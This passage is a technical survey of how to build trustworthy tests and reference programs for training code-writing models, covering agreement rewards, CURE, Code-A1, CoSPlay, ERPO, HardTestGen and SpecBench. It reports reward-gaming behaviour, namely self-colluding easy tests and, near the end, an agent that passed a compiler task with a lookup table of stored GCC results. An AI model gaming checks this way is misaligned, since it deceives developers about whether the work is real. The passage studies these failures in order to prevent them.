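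Such misreadings were the main remaining problem in Yu and colleagues' system. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. The agent wrote its tests before the code and could correct them, but neither helped when the tests left out the behaviour that the code got wrong.

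## Training models on agreement between their own programs

When one agent misreads a task and writes both programs, both are wrong in the same way and the agent receives full reward. Training the model on that reward makes it more likely to misread the task in the same way again. Developers are interested in training on agreement because trusted tests take a lot of work to write, whereas a model can easily produce its own programs and tests.

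### A toy case with two readings

Suppose a specification has a correct reading and an incorrect one, and a model writes two programs from it. Each program independently follows the correct reading with probability 0.4, and their outputs match if and only if they follow the same reading. Both are correct with probability 0.16 and both incorrect with probability 0.36, so 52% of pairs agree. If a developer keeps only those pairs and retrains the model on them, the share of correct programs falls from 0.4 to 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31.

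In general, one round changes a correct share *c* to

*c*² / (*c*² + (1 − *c*)²)

Each round therefore squares the ratio of correct to incorrect programs, from 2:3 to 4:9, 16:81 and 256:6,561.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share, starting from 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Correct share, starting from 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Pairs that agree, in either case | 52% | 57% | 72% | 93% |

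Training on agreement amplifies whichever reading is already more common. The last row is the same for both starting points, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell whether the model is getting better or worse.

The calculation assumes that the authors choose their readings independently and with the same probabilities. It also assumes that programs with the same reading always give the same outputs, that the tests include an input on which the two readings differ, and that the retrained model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Real training changes a model in smaller steps, so the drift would be slower. If both programs came from one session and always shared a reading, every pair would agree and the filter would leave the share at 0.4.

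When there are several incorrect readings, the correct one's share can grow even if it starts below one half. If it starts at 0.4 and two incorrect readings start at 0.3 each, its share rises to 0.47, then 0.61, then 0.83.

Average accuracy can rise at first even while the model gets worse on some tasks. Suppose the share of correct programs starts at 0.4 on half of the tasks and at 0.8 on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.62 in the first round, then falls to 0.58 in the second and 0.52 in the third. Over the three rounds, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct falls from almost 1 to 0.73, because the model has nearly stopped producing correct programs for half of the tasks.

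### CURE: rewards from trusted tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and unit tests. Their method, CURE, has the model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each task. Each test consists of an input and its expected output, so it works like a reference program for a single input. The training data also supply trusted tests, and these determine both rewards:

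- A program earns the number of trusted tests it passes. It counts as correct if it passes all of them.
- A generated test that accepts every correct program earns the number of incorrect programs it rejects.
- A generated test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each incorrect program it accepts.

To see the effect, take two correct circle programs and two with the circumcircle error. The table compares the CURE reward with two simpler ones. All three tests use the flat triangle (0,0), (10,0), (5,1):

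| Generated test | CURE reward | 1 if all correct programs pass | Share of all programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 6, expects "yes" | +2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Radius 14, expects "yes" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius 6, expects "no" | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column shows an agreement reward. It is highest for the easy test that every program passes, and it is the same for the test that exposes the error and the test that contains the error.

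The middle rule avoids the second problem but gives an easy test the same reward as one that exposes incorrect programs. The CURE paper warns that this encourages permissive tests and reports the effect on a 14-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps. With the middle rule, incorrect programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time and incorrect tests 14.7% of the time. With the CURE reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%.

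They also worked out when generated tests can identify correct programs without any trusted tests. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect test. With enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than an incorrect one if

*p*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*b*

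In the toy case, an incorrect program always fails correct tests and always passes incorrect ones, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The condition becomes *p* > 0.5, the same threshold as before. With the measured values, *a* = 36.5% and *b* = 9.1%, *p* needs to exceed only about 13%, because incorrect programs usually fail incorrect tests.

That figure is an average over many problems, and the result assumes that tests are independent samples. On a problem the model usually misreads, *p* may be much lower and *b* much higher. According to the CURE paper, counting passes can fail when tests are inaccurate, when the problem is ambiguous, or when the output has only two possible values. The circle task is ambiguous and has only two possible outputs.

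The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were trained on 4,500 contest problems. Across five benchmarks, the accuracy of their programs rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points and the accuracy of their tests by 37.8 points. Both accuracies also rose during training, so the reward is not the only evidence that the models improved.

In a further experiment, a model trained with CURE wrote the tests used to reward a different model. After 150 steps without trusted tests, the second model had improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. But the model that wrote the tests had learned from trusted tests, and it stayed fixed while the other trained. Its errors could still mislead the second model, but they could not grow from round to round as they could in the toy case.

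### Code-A1: separate models for programs and tests

A model that writes both programs and tests can also raise its reward by writing easy tests. It loses some reward as a tester but makes up for the loss with the reward its programs earn. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. It uses separate models with opposing rewards, one to write programs and one to write tests that make those programs fail.

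The tester reads a program and writes five tests for it. The harness runs each test's input through a trusted solution and replaces any wrong expected output with the correct one. It also saves the tests that programs fail, for use in later rounds. Let *H* be a program's pass rate on saved tests, *N* its pass rate on new tests, and *V* the share of new tests that were valid as written. When there are saved tests, the rewards are:

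Program: (*H* + *N*)/2

Tester: *V*/2 + (*H* − *N* + 1)/4

The tester therefore gets a higher reward for new tests that are harder than the saved ones, but the correct answers come only from the trusted solution.

The Code-A1 researchers compared this method with training on existing trusted tests ("golden tests") and with self-play, in which one model writes both programs and tests. The table shows average accuracy on three programming benchmarks:

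| Model size | Before training | Golden tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 beat self-play at every size, but by at most 1.5 points. To prevent collusion, the researchers hid the programs from the self-play model while it wrote tests. They never ran self-play with the programs visible, where they expected collusion, so the comparison does not show that collusion occurs.

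Code-A1's advantage over self-play seems to come from letting the tester read the program, which separate models are meant to make safe, and may not come from the separation itself. When the researchers hid the programs from Code-A1's tester too, the smallest model scored 55.00%, slightly below self-play. In Code-A1, the trusted solution corrects the expected outputs, so a faulty program can influence only which inputs the tester chooses. The advantage therefore need not contradict the finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that models write worse tests with faulty code in view.

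Reading the program can help the tester choose better inputs. One task was to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. One program mishandled repeated numbers but passed both the human-written tests and the tester's early ones. Later in training, the tester wrote inputs with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the error.

The tester did settle on trivial tests when the researchers used a different reward, which scored it only on validity. The programs' rewards then rose without a matching gain in ability. Easy tests can therefore inflate a reward, but here the tester wrote them because it had no incentive to find faults, not because the two roles colluded.

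Code-A1 needs a trusted solution for every training task, but suggests that a consensus among several generated programs might replace it. The most common answer would then become the trusted one, as in the toy case.

### CoSPlay: breaking suspicious matches

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own programs and tests without any trusted answers. For one problem at a time, it improves a pool of 16 programs and 16 tests over at most five rounds, then selects a program. The method does not train the model, but it is relevant to training because, like an agreement reward, it uses information about which programs pass which tests.

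To create a test, CoSPlay asks the model four times for the output on an input and keeps the test if at least three answers agree. This helps if the model is usually right. In the toy case, where each answer is correct with probability 0.4, 18% of inputs would produce a test with the correct output and 48% would produce one with the wrong output, so only 27% of the kept tests would be correct.

Each round then has four steps:

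1. CoSPlay replaces programs that pass no tests. It keeps tests that no program passes, because such a test may be correct and expose a bug that all the programs share.
2. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving out tests that none pass. It treats this as a possible match between a wrong program and a wrong test, and asks the model for a new test that avoids the same match.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving out tests that all pass, and asks the model to repair every program that fails it.
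4. It replaces all tests that every program passes or that no program passes.

The second step can counter an error that a few programs share, but the procedure can reinforce an error that most of them share. Suppose ten of the 16 circle programs use the circumcircle and the other six are correct. One test expects "no" for the flat triangle with radius 6, and another expects "yes". If all the programs pass every other test, the second step replaces the correct test, because only six programs pass it. The third step then revises the six correct programs to pass the wrong test.

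If all 16 programs had the error, none would pass the correct test. The first step would keep that test because it might reveal a shared bug. The fourth step would then discard it in the same round unless a repair had made at least one program pass it. Hu and colleagues argue that by then such a test is more likely to be wrong than useful. A harness could instead save these tests for a person to check.

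On average, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the method raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3% and the share of correct programs from 19.0% to 23.3%. The program the method finally selected was correct on 33.2% of problems, compared with 22.1% for the ordinary selection method, which chooses whichever of 16 programs passed the most generated tests. A model of the same size trained with CURE reached 32.9% with the ordinary selection method.

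Hu and colleagues used trusted answers only to measure the results after each round. They derived the same condition as the CURE researchers for when passing more tests is evidence that a program is correct, and they expect the method to fail when a model is too weak to meet that condition on a benchmark. In a variant without the initial stage, in which the model lists possible solutions and how each might fail, they found that the generated tests became worse at identifying correct programs over successive rounds.

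Such a decline affects only the current problem, because CoSPlay leaves the model unchanged. Training on the same information would carry the errors over to later problems.

### Test-time reinforcement learning: no trusted answers

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues apply it to programs. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the harness runs them on the example inputs from the problem statement and ten more that the model has generated. A program's reward is

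*s* = (inputs on which it gives the most common output) / (all inputs)

If several outputs tie for most common, each earns credit, but a crash earns none. Xu and colleagues call this the Probe Consensus Reward. In the toy case, the incorrect reading would have a majority in 72% of groups of 16 programs and the correct reading in 14%, and the two would tie in the rest.

They tested how well consensus predicts correctness by running the programs on hidden tests not used in the reward. Before training, about 74% of the programs from each of two models were wrong. Among programs with a consensus score of 0.5 or less, more than 91% were wrong. Among those with a perfect score, 44.2% were still wrong for the smaller model and 51.9% for the larger one. A program with low consensus is therefore very likely to be wrong, but even perfect consensus is weak evidence that a program is correct.

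Generating more inputs made the score better at separating right from wrong programs, but going beyond ten added little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ability rose from 0.706 with one input to 0.790 with ten and 0.799 with twenty. The programs may share many of the remaining errors, though the generated inputs may also keep missing the same rare cases.

Xu and colleagues then trained the models on LiveCodeBench problems. They compared GRPO using the consensus score, GRPO using public tests with correct outputs, and their own method, ERPO:

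| Problems solved | Smaller model, one attempt | Smaller model, 16 attempts | Larger model, one attempt | Larger model, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO, consensus score | 27.8% | 30.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| GRPO, public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| ERPO, consensus score | 36.7% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 50.9% |

Rewarding consensus directly made the models' first attempts slightly more accurate, but they solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. The toy example with a mixture of tasks shows the same pattern after one round, though the drop in the 16-attempt solve rate is still tiny. Training reduced the share of problems the smaller model solved within 256 attempts from 40.1% to 31.9%. Shared errors may not explain the whole drop, because GRPO with correct public tests also reduced the share, to 36.6%.

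ERPO uses the same scores more cautiously. It ignores the higher-scoring half of each group and updates the model mainly by making low-scoring programs less likely. A second term in its training objective keeps the model's outputs from becoming too random. Without such a limit, a simpler method that also penalised low consensus produced such random outputs after about 50 steps that its accuracy collapsed.

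ERPO still cannot correct an error that most programs share. If the ten circumcircle programs and six correct ones from the earlier example differ as two groups on one input, GRPO gives each faulty program an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. ERPO ignores eight of the faulty programs but keeps the other two, with their positive advantages, and all six correct ones, so the update still makes correct programs less likely. ERPO's gains depend on such cases being less common than those in which low-scoring programs are wrong.

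If all 16 programs agree on every input, their rewards are equal and the model gets no learning signal. In one such group, the task was to add up powers of a number and print "inf" if the total exceeded a billion. Two programs failed a hidden test where the total was 1,073,741,823, just over the limit. None of the generated inputs gave a total close enough to the limit to reveal the fault, so these two programs got the same consensus score as the other 14.

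### What can contradict a shared error

The four projects differ most in whether anything outside the model can show that an answer its programs agree on is wrong. Running a program can reveal a crash without any trusted answer to compare against, but it can't reveal that the programs all misread the task in the same way.

| Method | What can contradict a shared error | Where the researchers measured true accuracy | Harm measured or predicted |
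|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Trusted tests | During and after training | Measured: more permissive tests under a simpler reward |
| Code-A1 | A trusted solution | After training, though its training rewards also used corrected tests | Predicted: collusion. Measured: trivial tests when only validity earned reward |
| CoSPlay | Nothing outside the model | After each round | Measured: worse tests in a variant without the initial stage |
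| GRPO with consensus score | Nothing outside the model | During and after training | Measured: fewer problems solved in 16 attempts |
| ERPO | Nothing outside the model | During and after training | No lasting decline reported in 150 steps |

Trusted tests and solutions can contain errors too, but the model's own mistakes don't change them. If the model starts to favour a wrong reading of a task, programs based on that reading still fail the trusted tests, whereas a consensus reward increasingly favours them.

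None of these experiments followed a particular misreading through training, so the steady growth in the toy case remains a prediction about real models. The measured decline under direct consensus training fits that prediction. Xu and colleagues could detect this decline only because they tracked accuracy on the hidden tests, where the larger model's success rate in 16 attempts fell steadily.

*ZeroCoder* (2026) goes further than CURE by training one model as both programmer and tester without any trusted tests. The paper warns that simply training both roles together may never produce a reliable tester, because the model starts out worse at writing tests than at writing programs.

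*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning without trusted answers. It finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence all amplify what the model already prefers. These rewards improve results while the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but every method tested eventually collapsed, whatever its settings. ERPO tries to avoid this collapse by not rewarding high consensus directly, but 150 steps may be too few to tell whether it succeeds.

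## Obtaining a reference that makes different mistakes

Two programs can share an error because both follow the same misreading of the task, because both authors choose the same wrong method, or because the author of one has seen the other. The ways of obtaining a reference differ in which of these causes they remove:

| Source of the reference | Same misreading | Same wrong method | Sight of the solution |
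|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-written program | Less likely | Less likely | Ruled out |
| Same model, writing the reference first | Remains | Remains | Ruled out |
| Different model in its own session | Somewhat less likely | Somewhat less likely | Ruled out |
| Vote among several references | Remains if most share it | Remains if most share it | Depends on how each author worked |
| Slow brute-force program by the same model | Remains | Much less likely | Ruled out only in a separate session |

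### Programs that people have already written

A program written before the agent started cannot contain mistakes copied from the agent's solution, and its author probably had different habits. Almeida and colleagues found that a human-written program and a model-written one often failed together less frequently than two human-written or two model-written programs did. Some shared mistakes are still likely, because models learn from public code, including its mistakes.

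C compilers provide encouraging evidence. One research group spent almost three years running random programs through several compilers and reported about 300 bugs. It never saw two independently written compilers give the same wrong result. Most of the bugs were deep in the optimizers, where each compiler works on its own internal form of the program, so the developers had different problems to solve. The circle error, however, comes from the task itself, so any author can make it. The group's method also could not have revealed a bug that all the compilers shared.

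In a translation task, the original program's output counts as correct, so the solution has to copy its bugs. Suppose an old C function keeps a total in an 8-bit counter, which wraps around at 256. It adds 200 and 100 and returns 44, and a Rust translation earns reward only if it also returns 44. Only a requirement stated outside the program can show that the right answer was 300.

A human-written program may also contain unintended errors. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, are wrong. Their system, HardTestGen, takes up to eight human-written programs for each contest problem, starting with the most reliable sources. It accepts their outputs as correct if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the test inputs.

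He and colleagues then used these tests to judge programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had the official verdicts for comparison, and they varied the inputs while keeping the same method for finding the expected outputs:

| Test inputs | Share of accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 42.4% |
| The same, plus inputs from generator programs | 64.7% |
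| The same, plus inputs aimed at likely faults | 79.2% |

Even with good references, more than half of the programs accepted on easy inputs were wrong. Better tests also improved training. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 56.2% of 105 held-out problems within ten attempts before training. Training with HardTestGen's tests raised this to 64.8%, while training on the same problems with an older set of tests raised it only to 57.1%.

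### References written by models

If nobody has written a suitable program, a model can write the reference before the solution exists, so that the solution's code can't influence it. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, such influence cut the detection of hard faults from 25% to about 14%. The reference can still contain errors that come from the model's own misreadings or habits.

Expected answers can still be wrong when they are written first. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, asked a 9-billion-parameter model for five tests per contest problem, using only the problem description. Only 28.6% of the tests were fully correct, and training raised this to 42.5%. The model had to predict each output without running any code, so a reference program written from the same description might well do better.

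Using a different model to write the reference keeps the two programs from sharing mistakes peculiar to one model. The twelve-model experiment suggests a moderate benefit. Mixing models raised the gain from voting among five programs from 24% to 44% of the possible gain.

A vote among several references removes errors that only a minority make. *X-Coder* (2026) measured how often a vote still gives a wrong expected output. A model wrote several programs for each of 500 contest problems with known answers, and the most common output on each test counted as correct. With eight programs, the false-positive rate was 5.27%, and accuracy improved with more programs.

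The harm depends on how the wrong outputs are spread across problems. *X-Coder* used 20 tests per problem. If 5.27% of outputs were wrong at random, about 66% of problems would have at least one bad test, and an all-or-nothing reward would give 0 to every correct solution to those problems. If the wrong outputs were concentrated in problems that most programs misread, only about 5% of problems might be affected, but training on them would reinforce the misreading.

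Some projects discard inputs on which the references disagree. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* does this because disagreement often means that a problem has several valid answers or that someone has wrongly labelled a program as correct. However, this can remove the inputs that matter most. Suppose two circle references are correct, a third has the circumcircle error, and the harness keeps only inputs on which all three agree. The harness discards the flat triangle with radius 6, one of the five inputs in the original circle table. A solution with the circumcircle error matches the references on the remaining four and gets full reward. Setting disputed inputs aside for a person to check would be better.

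### Slow programs on small inputs

A brute-force program tries every possibility, much like the earlier grid search for circle centres, and is usually too slow for large inputs. HardTestGen includes an experimental version for problems with no human-written program:

1. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a brute-force program for the problem.
2. It writes a program that checks whether an input is valid, and ten small generators that each produce one difficult input.
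3. The brute-force program computes the expected outputs for these ten inputs.
4. The model adds one input of the maximum size. A solution passes this test if it returns any output before the time limit.

In one problem, the task is to decide whether two rows of cards can be made identical. Each card is marked with a letter or the symbol @. The player may reorder each row and must replace every @ with one of the letters a, t, c, o, d, e or r. The model could not solve the problem directly, but it wrote a brute-force program that tried every replacement and compared the sorted rows. On small inputs, the program's outputs agreed with the contest website every time. This approach is impractical for large inputs because four @ cards give 7⁴, or 2,401, combinations, while 20 give about 8 × 10¹⁶.

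This brute-force program doesn't need the counting argument that a fast solution uses, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in that argument. But if the model misses the list of seven letters and lets @ stand for any letter, both its fast program and its brute-force program would output "yes" for the rows "@" and "b", when the right answer is "no".

He and colleagues tested the method on 165 problems with 50 sample solutions each. They compared it with AceCoder, a method in which the model writes inputs and outputs directly and a second model's solution helps to filter out bad tests:

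| | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.49% | 2.59% |
| Brute-force outputs | 17.67% | 2.19% |

Wrong expected outputs cause tests to reject correct solutions, and the rate of such rejections hardly changed. The large improvement in the other column may therefore come mostly from harder inputs. The low rejection rate is still encouraging because it suggests that the brute-force programs seldom gave wrong answers on these problems.

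*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses brute force inside a multi-agent coding system. Before writing the fast solution, the model writes a brute-force program and a generator of small random inputs. The brute-force program must reproduce the examples in the problem statement. If it fails, the model has either misunderstood the task or made a programming error, and must revise the program. The system then compares the fast solution with the brute-force program on the random inputs.

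Brute force is also one of several strategies available to the agent that builds Solvita's tests. With Claude Opus 4.6, its tests caught 82.4% of wrong solutions and accepted 96.8% of correct ones. Adding a second agent that looks for inputs likely to break a solution raised detection to 92.8% and lowered acceptance of correct solutions to 96.0%. If half of all solutions were wrong, about 15% of accepted solutions would be wrong without the second agent and 7% with it. Li and colleagues measured the test-building agent as a whole, so these figures don't show how much brute force contributed.

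Tests on small inputs miss faults that appear only on large ones. Another problem in the HardTestGen paper is to compute the sum of the products of all pairs in a list, modulo 1,000,000,007. A fast method squares the total of the list, subtracts the sum of the squares and halves the result. The list can contain 200,000 numbers of up to a billion, so the square of the total can reach 4 × 10²⁸ and overflow a 64-bit integer, which holds values only up to about 9 × 10¹⁸.

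A solution that squares the total before taking the remainder is therefore right on small inputs and wrong on large ones. Solvita suggests at most six numbers, none above ten, so the total is at most 60 and its square at most 3,600. HardTestGen's brute-force version includes an input of maximum size, but uses it only to check that the solution finishes in time.

*AutoCode* (2025) combines small inputs with large random ones, extreme values and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. The last kind is necessary because inefficient programs can finish random inputs in time. In another HardTestGen example, a program must find the longest stretch of squares whose heights never rise. Every stretch is short when the heights are random, but an inefficient program is too slow when given 100,000 steadily falling heights. Large inputs can test speed without a reference, but checking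 the answers on them requires a second efficient program or some other method.

### Choosing a reference from many candidates

A harness can choose the program that behaves most like the others instead of taking a vote on each output. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called DiffCodeGen that chooses a final solution this way. A harness could use the same method to choose a reference.

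1. A model writes 18 programs for one task, either by answering the same prompt repeatedly or by answering 18 reworded versions.
2. A fuzzer mutates inputs for one of these programs for a minute and keeps those that make it run new parts of its code.
3. DiffCodeGen runs all 18 programs on the saved inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently.
4. It divides the programs into two groups by distance. From the larger group, it selects the program with the smallest total distance to the others.

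On LiveCodeBench, this raised the share of problems solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model and how it produced the candidates. GPT-4o mini improved most, from 40.9% to 54.4%. Dividing the programs into groups contributed little. For GPT-4.1 nano, choosing the most typical of all 18 programs solved 53.4% of problems, while using two groups solved 54.4%.

The method fails when most programs share a misconception or when an ambiguous description leads most of them to the wrong reading. He and colleagues acknowledge both cases but say that the larger group is right for the vast majority of tasks. For GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group contained at least 90% of the programs on 293 of 511 tasks, but the selected program was correct on only 278 tasks in total. Even if all 278 were among the 293, the tool would have chosen a wrong program on 15 tasks with near-unanimous agreement,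 and the real number is probably higher.

The choice of inputs can also hide an error. A program that always computes the circumcircle has no separate code for flat triangles, so the fuzzer is not especially likely to keep them. If no saved input reveals the error, the faulty and correct programs appear identical.

### Checks that need no second program

The person who sets a task can write worked examples, which are inputs with answers worked out by hand. These can expose a misreading that every model shares, but only on the inputs they cover. If a misreading changes the answer on 10% of inputs, three random examples have a 27% chance of revealing it. In the Launch Interceptor experiment, 18 of the 48 programs still contained the circle error even though the agents had 15 examples.

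Well-chosen examples do better. For the points (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8), the smallest enclosing circle has radius exactly 5. An example with these points, radius 5 and the answer "yes" shows the agent that a point on the edge counts as inside.

Another kind of check uses a property that every correct program must have. In the circle task, if two points are no further apart than the diameter, they must still fit when their midpoint is added, because a circle centred on the midpoint contains all three. For example, with radius 6, the answer for (0,0), (10,0) and their midpoint (5,0) must be "yes". No circle passes through three points on a line, so a program that relies on the circumcircle may crash or answer "no".

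Some circumcircle programs would pass because they treat points on a line as a special case. A more general version of the property detects them too. The circle around the midpoint contains any third point within one radius of the midpoint. The point (5,1) is 1 away from (5,0), so the flat triangle with radius 6 must give "yes". The circumcircle program answers "no", which proves it wrong without a reference.

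This property never requires a "no", so a program that always answers "yes" satisfies it. A second property could require a "no" whenever any two points are further apart than the diameter. But a program that only checks whether the greatest distance is at most the diameter satisfies both properties and still wrongly answers "yes" for (0,0), (6,0) and (3,4) with radius 3. Properties also depend on how their author reads the task. An agent that thinks points on the edge don't count would write "closer together than the diameter" and miss its own mistake.

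A developer can also test the comparison itself by planting known faults. The developer makes a copy of the reference, introduces a mistake and checks whether the harness reports a difference. With a correct reference, the five inputs in the original circle table detect two of these three planted faults:

| Planted fault | Input that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Uses the circumcircle | (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) with radius 6 |
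| Checks only the greatest distance | (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) with radius 3 |
| Treats points on the edge as outside | None |

The last fault goes undetected because none of the five inputs has a radius equal to the smallest enclosing circle's. The developer should add one that does, such as the right triangle above. Planted faults can also show that a numerical tolerance is too generous. They do not show that the reference is correct, because a harness can detect every fault planted in a reference that was already wrong.

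Liang and colleagues used real wrong solutions for a similar purpose, counting how many the model's correct tests detected for each problem. Training increased the share of correct tests from 28.6% to 42.5%, but the share of wrong solutions detected rose only from 12.2% to 14.2%. When they removed the reward for detection, the model wrote more correct tests but chose weaker inputs. Even with every expected output corrected, those inputs would have detected 21.6% of the wrong solutions, down from 24.1% before training. This model's tests still detected slightly more wrong solutions than those of a model trained for the same time with the detection rewards, because more of its expected outputs were correct.

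### Visible and held-out tests in larger programs

The parts of a larger program can each work alone but fail together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that each check one feature, while the held-out tests combine the same features without adding requirements. EvilGenie's held-out tests were instead of the same kind as its visible ones. *SpecBench* defines the gap between visible and held-out performance as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

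Agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the task's reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

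The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that did not work together. One database could correctly join tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries. It passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

One agent cheated on a task to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

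A harness that generates new inputs for a live reference would expose the lookup table at once. It would expose the database fault only if those inputs combined features. Letting the agent see such combinations reduced the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

The inputs should also include invalid ones. A separate compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the gap came from programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as ones that declare a variable twice. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 programs, all valid.

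### A worked choice for the circle task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write a fast circle function. The developer should start with checks that settle what the task means, because whoever writes any later reference will rely on that meaning.

1. The developer writes a few examples by hand, with at least one for each ambiguity. The right triangle with radius 5 catches programs that exclude the edge. Programs that use the circumcircle or the greatest distance still pass.
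2. The harness checks the two properties on many random triangles. This catches the circumcircle error and still needs no reference. The greatest-distance error remains.
3. A different model writes a slow reference in its own session, from the description and the examples. For instance, it can try four centres: the midpoint of each pair of points and the centre of the circumcircle. It answers "yes" if any centre is within the given radius of all three points. For (0,0), (6,0) and (3,4) with radius 3, none is, so it answers "no" and exposes the greatest-distance error. The reference must pass the first two checks, and the harness keeps it where the agent cannot edit it.
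4. The developer plants faults in copies of the reference and adds inputs until the comparison detects each one.
5. During training, a person reviews a sample of the inputs on which solutions and the reference differ. If there are too many to review, the developer adds an independently written human program and gives priority to inputs on which the two references disagree.

The first two steps take little effort and can also reveal mistakes in the reference, so they are worth doing even when a trusted human-written program is available. That program can replace the slow reference in the third step.

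If the circle function is one condition in a larger program, like the Launch Interceptor, the harness also needs held-out inputs that combine conditions. It should compare each condition's result as well as the final decision, since the final decision can be right even when a condition's result is wrong.
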